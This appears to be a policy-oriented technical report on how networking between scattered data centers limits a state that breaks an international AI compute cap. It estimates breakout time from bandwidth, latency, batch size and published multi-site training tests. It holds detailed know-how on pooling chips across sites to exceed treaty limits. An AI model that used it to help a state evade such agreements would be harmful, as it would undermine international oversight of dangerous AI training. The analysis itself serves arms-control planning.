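# Networking limits on combining AI chips at separate sites into one training run

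## Breakout time and what makes many chips one cluster

Training a large AI model takes thousands of AI chips (processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) working on a single calculation. Developers usually install them on one campus and connect them with a purpose-built network. Several proposed international agreements would cap the computation used to train any one model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A state that leaves such an agreement may own enough chips to go far beyond the cap but have them spread across dozens or hundreds of data centers. The links between those sites slow training by an amount that depends on the network hardware, the training method and how quickly the state can improve either.

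Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to stop complying with a cap until it has trained a model above the cap. The term comes from nuclear agreements, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened that time from two or three months to about twelve. Estimates for Iran differ partly because analysts disagree about how quickly it could reconfigure its centrifuges. Estimates for AI face the same difficulty, because a state has to rearrange its chips before training can start. Building a bomb also takes longer than producing the fissile material. A leaked assessment for the Israeli defense minister in 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for the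 bomb. Similarly, a dangerous AI system requires data, good algorithms and staff who can keep a large run going, as well as the computing for a run above the cap.

A proposal that appeared in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would use breakout time to set the terms of an AI pause. A skilled, well-funded team starting with the models and chips the pause allows should need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The range includes a margin for error, because governments react slowly and the author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year. The author thinks self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, and so suggests destroying the weights (the learned parameters) of at least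 the strongest existing models. A stricter limit on chips can make up for a looser limit on models, so a pause that permits a stronger model and N chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and 2N chips. The proposal does not factor in where the chips are, but it should if scattering them would delay a defector by many months.

A state could also break an agreement in secret, but open departure may be more likely. Plan A is a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown between the United States and China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate of a roughly 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and puts the risk of a covert project overtaking it at around 20%. Both figures are personal judgments.

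How much a delay matters depends on how much time the other side needs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding chips, with computing capacity doubling every six months. The time the trailing country needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable once the window for a response drops below 6.89 months. Gan presents the calibration as illustrative, and the trailing country in the model also catches up by using ideas that leak from the leader. Still, if the critical window is about seven months, an extra month of delay matters a good deal and an extra day hardly at all.

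### The formula

For a state that trains openly, with chips that already have power and staff, breakout time has two parts, a wait and a computation:

**breakout time = preparation time + required FLOP / (chips × speed per chip × utilization × efficiency factor)**

*Preparation time* is the time needed to obtain, install and test network equipment before the sites can train together. *Required FLOP* is the size of the run, which depends on the cap and how far the state wants to exceed it. *Speed per chip* is the peak rate on the data sheet. Analysts usually convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). *Utilization* is the share of the peak rate that a well-connected cluster turns into useful training; chips lose the rest waiting for memory, data and one another. The *efficiency factor*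 is the share of that useful training that remains when the chips are at separate sites. A factor of 1 means no loss.

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research group Epoch AI, considers a hypothetical run of 5e28 FLOP on a 10-gigawatt set of data centers with a combined peak of 2e22 FLOP per second and 30% utilization. Dividing the run's total FLOP by 30% of the peak rate gives about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, which Epoch AI rounds to 100. Epoch AI designs the network between the sites to slow the run by at most 5%, or five days, which corresponds to an efficiency factor of about 0.95. At a factor of 0.5, the same run would take more than six months.

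Utilization alone can change an estimate of training time by a factor of three. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that a run of 1e22 FLOP on 16 H100s takes around one week. At 1e15 FLOP per second each, the chips need 7.2 days at full utilization and 24 days at 30% utilization.

The network between sites acts on preparation time and on the efficiency factor. It can also reduce the number of chips, if the state leaves out sites too small or too remote to be worth connecting. If T is the computing time with all the chips at one site, scattering them adds

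**preparation time + T × (1 / efficiency factor − 1)**

to the breakout time. A factor of 0.8 costs 24 days on a 96-day run but only two and a half days on a ten-day run. For a state with a very large stock of chips, then, the wait for equipment is the greater part of the delay, and more chips do nothing to shorten it.

### How many chips train one model

Training adjusts the long list of numbers, called parameters, that make up a model. The chips take a batch of text, run it through the model to produce predictions (the forward pass), measure the error, and work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to it (the backward pass). The result is the gradient, a small correction for every parameter. The chips apply these corrections (the update) and start on the next batch.

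Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Extra chips can share the work within a step or process a larger batch, but beyond the critical batch size, more data per step brings sharply diminishing returns. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives roughly 1.8 million steps of five seconds each. In synchronous training, all the chips must hold the same updated parameters at the end of every step, and this requirement makes them one cluster.

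### Ways of splitting the work

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training across chips. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. The groups then sum their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, and each applies the same total to its copy. Sites can differ in size because each can take a share of the batch proportional to its computing capacity.

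Pipeline parallelism splits a model's stack of layers among groups of chips, with each group holding a consecutive run of layers called a stage. A stage passes its intermediate results to the next stage during the forward pass and receives gradients back during the backward pass. To keep all the stages busy, engineers split the batch into many microbatches that follow one another down the pipeline.

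Tensor parallelism splits the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer, so the chips must combine partial results several times per layer. In mixture-of-experts models, a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so tokens travel to other chips and back at every such layer. For very long texts, context parallelism also spreads one sequence over several chips.

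Training runs at this scale combine most of these forms of parallelism, placing each according to the network it needs. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges runs that span several buildings. Data parallelism uses the links between buildings, and pipeline parallelism uses the links between zones, the large blocks of chips inside a building. Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay within a single zone because they need both high bandwidth and low latency.

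Data parallelism copes with slow links partly because chips can communicate while they compute. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the chips can start exchanging that layer's gradient while they still compute the earlier layers, and they sit idle only for the final part of the exchange. In Meta's arrangement, data parallelism also sends data between buildings just twice per step, once for gradients and once for parameters. A pipeline that runs from one building to another does so twice for every microbatch and every portion of the model, and any transfer that doesn't overlap with computation delays the whole step.

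Pipeline parallelism and data parallelism also differ in how the amount of data they send scales. Let H be the width of the model's internal vectors, S the number of tokens in a sequence and m the number of sequences in a microbatch. Each transfer between pipeline stages is proportional to H × S × m and recurs for every microbatch. For each layer of an ordinary ("dense") model, data parallelism exchanges an amount proportional to the layer's parameter count, 4H² + 3HF, where F is the width of the layer's feed-forward part. This amount does not depend on batch size, so doubling the number of microbatches doubles the pipeline traffic but leaves the data-parallel traffic unchanged.

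In a mixture-of-experts model, each additional expert adds parameters, so data-parallel traffic grows with the number of experts while pipeline traffic stays constant. For these models, Li and colleagues find that pipeline parallelism works better than data parallelism between buildings when the links have low bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts designs are now common, so a state would have to choose the model's architecture and plan the network together.

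### Three levels of network

Scale-up networks join the chips within a rack or pod, scale-out networks join the racks within a site, and scale-across networks join separate buildings or sites. The first drop in bandwidth per chip comes between scale-up and scale-out. Nvidia rates the scale-up links in its 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack at 1.8 terabytes per second per chip, counting both directions, or 7.2 terabits per second each way. The ports that leave the rack carry 400 gigabits per second per chip each way, one eighteenth as much.

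Beyond the rack, the usual measure is oversubscription, the ratio of the capacity leaving a zone or building to the capacity inside it. At 1:8, chips with 400-gigabit ports each have 50 gigabits per second for traffic to other buildings if they all send at once. The ratios and delays below the first row come from Li and colleagues, and the delay in the first row comes from Epoch AI.

| Network | What it joins | Capacity | Latency |
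|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Chips in a rack or pod | 7.2 terabits per second per chip, each way | About 1 microsecond or less per hop |
| Scale-out | Racks and zones, up to about 5 km | 400 gigabits per second per chip; 1:2 to 1:4 between zones | 20–30 microseconds between zones |
| Scale-across, one region | Buildings tens of kilometers apart | About 1:3 to 1:8 | 50 microseconds or more |
| Scale-across, several regions | Sites hundreds of kilometers apart | 1:8 or worse | 100 microseconds to several milliseconds |

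These figures describe networks that a company built for training. A data center that only answers customers' requests may have no comparable connection to the outside. Epoch AI treats 10 gigabits per second as typical for a business internet connection, and a single NVL72 rack can send out data 2,880 times as fast.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how many bits a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to arrive whatever the size of the message. To a first approximation,

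**transfer time = latency + message size / bandwidth**

Epoch AI calculates that sending the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model, tiny by present standards, takes just under a second over a business connection with 10 gigabits per second of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 9 gigabits, so bandwidth accounts for 0.9 seconds and latency for 0.1. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore save 0.45 seconds, while halving the latency would save only 0.05. A one-kilobyte message takes about 0.1 seconds on the same link, nearly all of it latency, so even a thousand times more bandwidth would barely speed it up.

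A state can buy more bandwidth by lighting more fiber and installing more equipment at the ends, but it can't buy a way around the travel time of light in fiber. That takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km. Equipment adds to this latency. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI describes a fixed delay for loading and unloading data at every connection, so the total grows with the number of connections. Epoch AI estimates that the switches at each site add about 28 microseconds, as much as 5 or 6 km of fiber, so cable accounts for nearly all of the delay across a few dozen distant sites.

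Whether the latency floor matters depends on how often the chips must wait for each other. A network spanning 4,800 km has a latency of 24 milliseconds, which is negligible if the sites exchange gradients once in a five-second step. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow even at 1,000 km. Suppose a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each of the 400 exchanges must finish before the next can start, and each takes at least 5 milliseconds at that distance. One forward and backward pass would therefore spend at least two seconds waiting, and the state could not reduce that delay by laying more fiber.

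Latency can also prevent a high-bandwidth link from reaching its full speed. Li and colleagues give the limit on throughput as message size divided by latency. At 500 km, with 2.5 milliseconds of delay in the fiber, 8-megabyte messages allow at most 3.2 gigabytes per second on a port that could carry 50. Messages of 256 megabytes would fill the port. Data parallelism over long distances therefore works best when the software gathers gradients into large messages. But the arrangement of the chips can still make transfers small. When Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 chips exchanging gradients in a ring, each transfer carried only a small piece, and latency dominated the exchange.

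### What a state can do with scattered chips

One option is to connect the sites with fast links and train synchronously, with data parallelism between sites and all other parallelism within them. This needs switches, fiber and optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back. Most of the added time is preparation. Once the links are running, the efficiency factor can be close to 1, as in Epoch AI's design, which loses at most 5%.

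A state can keep its existing links and synchronize its sites rarely. In low-communication training, of which DiLoCo is the best-known method, each site takes many steps alone before the copies of the model are combined again. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut the intensity of synchronization by a factor of up to 500, potentially enough for ordinary internet speeds. Preparation then takes little more than software work, but the loss moves into the efficiency factor, where it is harder to measure because a run can finish on schedule and still yield a worse model. Models of about 10 billion parameters trained this way scored below comparable models, though Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear how much that indicates about the method's potential. They also leave open whether similar savings are possible for tensor and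 pipeline parallelism. This matters for a state with hundreds of small facilities, because with data parallelism alone every site needs enough chip memory for a complete copy of the model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that volunteers and startups are unlikely to amass enough chips for it this decade. A state that already owns enough chips does not have that problem.

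A state can instead move its chips to one place. The efficiency factor returns to 1, but the chips compute nothing while they travel, and the destination needs power, cooling and a local network for all of them. Build times for new data centers are the closest guide to how long this takes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site, and on that basis recommends four months' notice before a state may withdraw from a treaty. A state with spare power and empty halls at its largest campus could probably move its chips faster than that, but it might not if it first had to remove them from hundreds of sites.

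The state could combine these options. It could start training immediately with rare synchronization while crews install links between its largest sites, switch those sites to synchronous training when the links are ready, and truck in the chips from sites too small to connect.

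## Calculated traffic between sites in synchronous training

A state that wants to train synchronously across its sites first has to work out how fast the links between them must be. It can get a rough answer from the size of the model, the length of the fiber and the number of training steps. For one exchange of gradients,

**synchronization time = bits sent over each link / link bandwidth + propagation delay**

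The propagation delay is 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, and the gradient usually takes 2 bytes per parameter. The number of copies of the gradient that cross each link depends on how the sites organize the exchange. Each of 23 sites would send 22 copies per step if it sent its gradient to all the others, but it sends fewer than two with a ring all-reduce.

### The ring all-reduce

Suppose four sites, A to D, form a ring, and each has computed its own gradient for the same model. Each site cuts its gradient into four equal chunks. In the first round, A sends chunk 1 to B, B sends chunk 2 to C, C sends chunk 3 to D and D sends chunk 4 to A. Every site adds the chunk it receives to its own copy of that chunk. In the next round, each site passes on the chunk it has just added to, so chunk 1, now the sum of A's and B's versions, goes to C. After three rounds, each site holds the complete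 sum of one chunk (D has chunk 1, for example). The sites then pass these sums around the ring for three more rounds, until every site has all four.

Each site has now sent six chunks, or one and a half gradients. With M sites, each sends 2(M − 1)/M gradients, which is always less than two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that participants who pass partial sums to one another cannot use less traffic than this. Adding up one number across M participants takes at least M − 1 messages before anyone can hold the total, and each of the other M − 1 participants must then receive at least one more message to learn it.

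The limit is looser if network equipment adds up some of the gradients. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes using programmable chips at the edge of the long-distance network to sum the incoming gradients. It combines this with multicast, in which the network copies one outgoing stream to several destinations. Each site could then send its gradient once and receive the sum once, which is about half the ring's traffic.

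Fiber links carry data in both directions at the same time, so the sites can send half the traffic clockwise and half counterclockwise. Each link then carries (M − 1)/M of a gradient in each direction. In Epoch AI's version, the partial sums for each chunk travel to a meeting point from both sides, and the total travels back out the same way. The exchange therefore takes one trip around the ring instead of two.

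The load on each link thus hardly depends on the number of sites, but each added site needs another full-capacity link, even if the site is small.

### Links for a model of a trillion parameters

The gradient of a model with 1 trillion parameters is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. When one link joins two sites, each site sends 16 terabits per step. On a ring of 23 sites, every link carries 15.3 terabits in each direction. The table assumes 16 terabits and five seconds of computing per step. Without overlap, the chips stop while the sites exchange gradients. With full overlap, the exchange runs during the computing, and the chips wait only if the exchange takes longer than five seconds.

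| Link bandwidth | Time to send 16 terabits | Efficiency factor without overlap | Efficiency factor with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 s | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 Tbit/s | 16 s | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 s | 0.76 | 1 |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.16 s | 0.97 | 1 |

Distance barely changes these results. Two sites 1,000 km apart need about 10 milliseconds for the partial sums to go one way and the totals to come back.

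Real systems fall between the two right-hand columns. The backward pass does roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic, so a site can't start sending until about a third of the way through the step. If the site splits its share of the batch into several passes and adds up the results, it has to wait for the last pass. The backward pass produces the first layer's gradient last, and the next forward pass starts with that layer, so the chips wait for at least one trip around the ring.

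*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates such timelines event by event and reports that latency can significantly reduce the overlap of computation and communication, even when data centers are only tens to hundreds of kilometers apart. At 100 km, the fiber adds half a millisecond each way. This delay can only matter much if steps are very short or the software sends the gradient as many small messages, each waiting for the one before. Neither has to be true of a large run with steps of several seconds.

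### Critical batch size

A state could synchronize less often by putting more tokens into each batch, but it gains little from this beyond the critical batch size. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. While batches are small, doubling their size halves the number of steps without increasing the total tokens needed. Once the estimate is precise, adding tokens to each batch barely reduces the number of steps.

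Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two formulas. Let B be the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. To reach a given quality, a run needs

**tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)** and **steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)**

where D_min and S_min are the fewest tokens and the fewest steps that could ever be enough. At the critical batch size a run needs twice the minimum of both. A batch ten times larger than that would cut the steps by another 45%, but it would take 5.5 times as many tokens, and so 5.5 times as much computing.

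Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) had found almost the same exponent in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, with a different training setup and models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues also fits an older experiment with Google's language model BERT. It puts the critical batch size for that run at about 12 million tokens, and the engineers got no speedup from doubling the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens.

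For a run on 30 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, the formula gives a critical batch size of roughly 160 million tokens and 185,000 steps. If the exchanges don't overlap with computing, they lengthen the run by the number of steps times the synchronization time. For the trillion-parameter model, this adds 342 days at 100 Gbit/s, 34 days at 1 Tbit/s, 3.4 days at 10 Tbit/s and about 8 hours at 100 Tbit/s. The added time is the same whether the state has 50,000 chips or 500,000, because extra chips shorten the computing between exchanges but not the exchanges themselves.

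The state can reduce traffic by training a smaller model on more tokens. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens keeps the total computation the same and halves the size of each exchange. The run needs about 45% more steps, so total traffic falls by about 27%. Bergsma and colleagues consider only computing time and reach a related conclusion, that small models trained on unusually many tokens can be the best choice when speed matters.

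### A 23-site run on ten gigawatts

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the same arithmetic to a much larger model, trained in a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run. Few places could supply that much power to a single campus, so Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. Data centers next to all 23 plants would together hold about 51,000 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber.

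The hypothetical model is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which only 4 trillion are active for any one token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI chose one huge pretraining run as a stress test. In practice, a developer would probably spend much of this computing on generating synthetic data and on reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread across sites.

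At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). With steps of about five seconds, the 5% limit on delay allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the ring, and sending the data over links of 6 petabits per second in each direction takes another 190 milliseconds, so each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in all. If the chips sit idle during every exchange, this adds about four and a half days over the run's 1.8 million steps, just within Epoch AI's limit of five days.

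Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a submarine cable across the Atlantic. The chips could still fill a link that fast. Each NVL72 rack has 28.8 terabits per second of external bandwidth, so the smallest site, with about 1,530 racks, has 44 petabits per second. Filling its two links takes 12 petabits per second.

That comparison also gives a minimum size for a site. To fill two links of 6 petabits per second, a site needs at least 417 racks, or about 30,000 GPUs, and those racks would have no ports left for anything else. Epoch AI notes that other devices on site could do the adding and halve the load on the GPU servers. Even so, dozens of smaller facilities could not join this run on equal terms. For the trillion-parameter model, seven racks could fill two links of 100 terabits per second.

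Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at about $410 million:

- Digging the trenches and laying the fiber costs about $290 million. Burying it costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the 120 pairs of fiber themselves cost only $6,700 per kilometer. Each pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s.
- Switches cost about $120 million, at 240 per site and roughly $20,000 each.

The total excludes amplifiers, and the list of costs doesn't include the transponders that put signals onto the fiber. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks another $150 billion, so even a network costing several times the total would add little to the budget.

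### What the 23-site result depends on

The five-day figure depends on several assumptions, some of which fit a company planning ahead better than a state that leaves an agreement.

- The network is newly built, and it carries nothing but training traffic. The 100 days start when it is ready. *GeoPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to run pipeline parallelism over ordinary links between data centers, starts from the opposite premise. Distant data centers usually share regional links with limited bandwidth, and the paper calls dedicated networks of this kind impractical.
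- There are a couple of dozen sites, and all of them are large. Epoch AI says that 1,000 or more sites would require different strategies for bandwidth, switches and delays at each hop.
- Each site already works well as a cluster, with 30% utilization. Epoch AI sets aside the problems of coordinating chips inside a site.
- The model has 18 parameters for every active one. The sites exchange gradients for all the parameters but compute only with the active ones. A dense model of 4 trillion parameters would need about the same arithmetic and one-eighteenth of the bandwidth, roughly 330 terabits per second.
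- The run uses 500 tokens per active parameter, far more than the 20 or so that make the best use of a given amount of computing. More tokens allow a larger batch, which leaves more time between exchanges.
- Computing and sending do not overlap at all. This is pessimistic, and better software would reduce the delay.

The batch size is the least certain input. The largest training set in the experiments by Bergsma and colleagues had about 550 billion tokens, and the hypothetical run has some 3,600 times as many. The estimate also depends on how the critical batch size is defined. Zhang and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would give, whereas the definition behind Epoch AI's batch of 1.1 billion tokens allows twice the minimum number of tokens. Their formula gives about 360 million tokens for this run, or a step every 1.5 seconds. An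 exchange of 220 milliseconds would then add up to 14% to the training time, which is 14 extra days instead of the five added with the larger batch.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four published formulas for the optimal batch size, the one that gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens. Extrapolated to a run of 2,000 trillion tokens, the formulas give optimal batch sizes from about 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens. If the run takes 100 days, each step would last between 0.2 and 12.5 seconds, and at the short end the exchange between sites would take longer than the computing. However, a developer can go somewhat above the optimum without wasting much computing. In Schaipp's data, the largest batch size that wastes no more than 5% of the computing is about four times the smallest.

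A run at the critical batch size also yields a weaker model than the same number of tokens could produce in smaller batches, and the five days don't include this loss. A single campus using the same batch size would have the same loss, but its faster network would let it use smaller batches. Splitting a run across sites may therefore also reduce the model's quality.

### The limits calculated in 2024

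A year before the 23-site calculation, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarizes the work of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, was more pessimistic about very large runs, even on a single cluster. It estimated that a three-month run could not use its chips efficiently beyond about 2e28 FLOP. The largest known run at the time had used about 5e25 FLOP. At the usual growth of four to five times a year, developers would reach the limit in about three years.

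The limit arises because spreading a model over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices to multiply. If the sides of the matrices shrink by half, the arithmetic falls to an eighth, but the data to read and write falls only to a quarter. Beyond a certain point, the chips spend most of their time moving data. Faster links between chips would solve only part of the problem, because chips also have to read data from their own memory.

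Epoch AI also calculated a "latency wall" at about 2e31 FLOP, which no amount of bandwidth would remove. Suppose that a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, and that tensor parallelism requires four exchanges per layer in each step. All the steps have to fit into the training time, so

**N ≤ training time × batch size / (80 × number of layers × latency)**

For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the number of parameters, N, can be at most about 400 trillion. With the 5 milliseconds of delay between sites 1,000 km apart, the same formula would limit the model to about 650 billion parameters and the run to only 5e25 FLOP, near the size of the largest runs of 2024.

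The estimates of batch size have changed most since then. The 2024 model started from batches of a few million tokens and assumed they would grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues published their formula a few days before the analysis appeared, and Epoch AI found that with this formula efficiency would drop at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. Estimates by Bergsma and colleagues the following year also supported growth faster than the cube root. By October 2025, Epoch AI was describing a run of 5e28 FLOP, above its earlier limit, with the chips at 23 separate sites.

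Developers have also moved toward training on many more tokens per parameter, which allows larger batches. The formulas may still be too cautious because they come from experiments with the Adam family of optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates). A newer optimizer, Muon, allows larger batches, but its effect on the formulas remains an open question, according to Schaipp.

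### Failures, congestion and engineering time

Calculations like these assume that the equipment works. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, lists what centralized training assumes: a fast network with a fixed and known layout, identical chips, and a stable set of hardware that seldom fails. A state that pools chips from many owners may have several generations of hardware and links of uneven quality. A ring runs only as fast as its slowest link, however the sites divide the batch.

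A synchronous run also stops when any site stops, unless the software can continue without it. If each site were available 99% of the time and failures were independent, all 23 sites would be running together 79% of the time. With 200 sites, they would all be running together 13% of the time.

Broken links are easier to handle. If one link in a ring of 23 sites fails, the other 22 links still form a chain that can carry the whole exchange with about 5% more traffic on each, provided the software can reroute it. A second break would split the sites into two groups. Individual transmission errors matter least, because Epoch AI expects about one damaged packet per exchange and resending it takes about a millisecond.

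Congestion is harder to calculate because it depends on what else is using the network. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of formulas for estimating the performance of machine-learning systems, uses a fixed bandwidth for each type of network and notes that real networks may suffer congestion that these figures miss. A dedicated ring avoids traffic from other users, though the training job's own messages can still collide in the switches. Tests such as Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart are a better guide to these losses.

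The formulas leave out the time engineers need to get everything working. Epoch AI mentions more complicated scheduling, synchronization and checkpointing (saving the run's state so that it can resume after a failure), and construction permits across several US states, but doesn't estimate how long these would take. If a government had to dig 4,800 km of trenches before it could start, the preparation would almost certainly take far longer than the five days lost to exchanging gradients.

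## Tests of synchronous training over long and narrow links

The formula for synchronization time leaves out congestion, lost packets and poor overlap between computing and sending. Engineers can measure their effect by training the same model twice with the same number of chips, once at a single site and once split between sites. In most published tests of this kind, engineers increased the distance and either kept the bandwidth high or didn't disclose it. Engineers at Meta mainly varied the bandwidth.

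### Nvidia's run between Chicago and Ashburn

Nvidia's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* (2025) describes the largest of these comparisons. Nvidia engineers trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on 1,536 GPUs there and 1,536 in another Oracle data center in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilization fell from 51% to 49%, so the split run took about 4% longer. The round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice the time light needs to travel through 2,000 km of fiber, which suggests that the cable took a long detour.

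The software keeps tensor parallelism inside each data center and exchanges gradients between the two with a hierarchical all-reduce. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's sum for one piece of the gradient. Each chip then exchanges its piece with the other site, and the chips at each site share the completed pieces. The long link therefore carries one combined gradient per site instead of a separate one from every copy of the model. The software also cuts the exchange into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing or communicating locally.

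Nvidia sells the GPUs and published the result to announce a new version of its training software. Nvidia doesn't give the link's bandwidth, the figure a state would most need, so the 96% could come from a link with plenty of spare capacity or from one that was nearly full. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 5.4 terabits, which takes 5.4 seconds to send at 1 Tbit/s and 54 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. Less importantly, Nvidia lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000 GPUs rather than the stated 3,072.

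### Operators' tests in China and Japan

Chinese network operators have tested training over distances from tens of kilometers within one city to more than 1,000 km. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 et al., 2025), a white paper from the Chinese research institute Purple Mountain Laboratories, mentions a 1,500 km run on mixed types of chips by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom. 周, 孙 and colleagues regret that the industry announces many such results but discloses few details.

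In the journal paper *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) from China Telecom and Huawei connected 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 km apart and held the performance loss to 3%. They changed the all-reduce to control the traffic inside each data center, adjusted the traffic of individual servers and gave critical packets priority. Setups without these changes performed worse.

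China Telecom has announced two more results through the trade press. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* describes training a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 km of installed fiber, possibly in the same trial. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports a run with 177 billion parameters over 500 km. The operator looped the signal between Tianjin and Beijing, which are much closer together, so that it traveled the full 500 km and the delay was real. The chips could send 102.4 Tbit/s, 32 times the 3.2 Tbit/s that the link carried.

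Only the Japanese operator NTT published results for both a good and a poor connection. According to NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS's *GPU over APN*, its engineers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six H100s, in three servers split between two data centers 35 km apart. They used a dedicated 100 Gbit/s optical link and then the ordinary internet, and repeated both runs with added delay to simulate a distance of 3,000 km.

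| Test | Chips | Distance | Training time (one site = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, dedicated link | 6 | 35 km | 1.005 |
| Lei and colleagues | 1,024 | 120 km | about 1.03 |
| Developing Telecoms, 175 billion parameters | 1,024 | 120 km | less than 1.05 |
| Developing Telecoms, 177 billion parameters | 1,024 | 500 km | 1.01–1.03 |
| Nvidia | 3,072 | 1,000 km | about 1.04 |
| NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, dedicated link | 6 | 3,000 km (emulated) | 1.07 |
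| NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, internet | 6 | 35 km | 4.66 |
| NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS, internet | 6 | 3,000 km (emulated) | 5.10 |

The companies behind these figures sell chips, network equipment or connections, so they have a reason to publish their best runs. Still, they used different hardware and software, and every run over a dedicated link lost less than a tenth of its performance.

*GeoPipe* comes from a university team in Beijing with help from Huawei. The team ran pipeline parallelism across 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in three data centers, joined by 120 km of fiber carrying 3.2 Tbit/s. In an ordinary pipeline schedule, a stage that sends its results to another site may have to wait for a gradient to come back before it can continue. GeoPipe's stages run extra forward passes at the start of each step so they have work to do while the data travels. This takes more chip memory, because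 a stage must keep the intermediate results of each extra pass.

GeoPipe's schedule reduced the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79% and the time per step by about 9%. If both figures describe the same configuration, the chips were idle about 11% of the time under the ordinary schedule and 2% under GeoPipe's. The team compared the two schedules with each other but not with training at a single site, so the test doesn't give an efficiency factor.

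### Meta's tests of narrow links

In tests at Meta, Li and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters on two clusters of 64 H100s each, and reduced the bandwidth by shutting off some of the 48 connections between them. Oversubscription was 1:1.33 with all 48 working, and 1:4, 1:8 and 1:16 with 16, 8 and 4 left. For a dense model with 17 billion parameters, they used 64 H100s in a research cluster and wrote software that limited the bandwidth between GPUs in different simulated buildings. At 1:16, a GPU with a 400-gigabit port has 25 Gbit/s for traffic to the other building.

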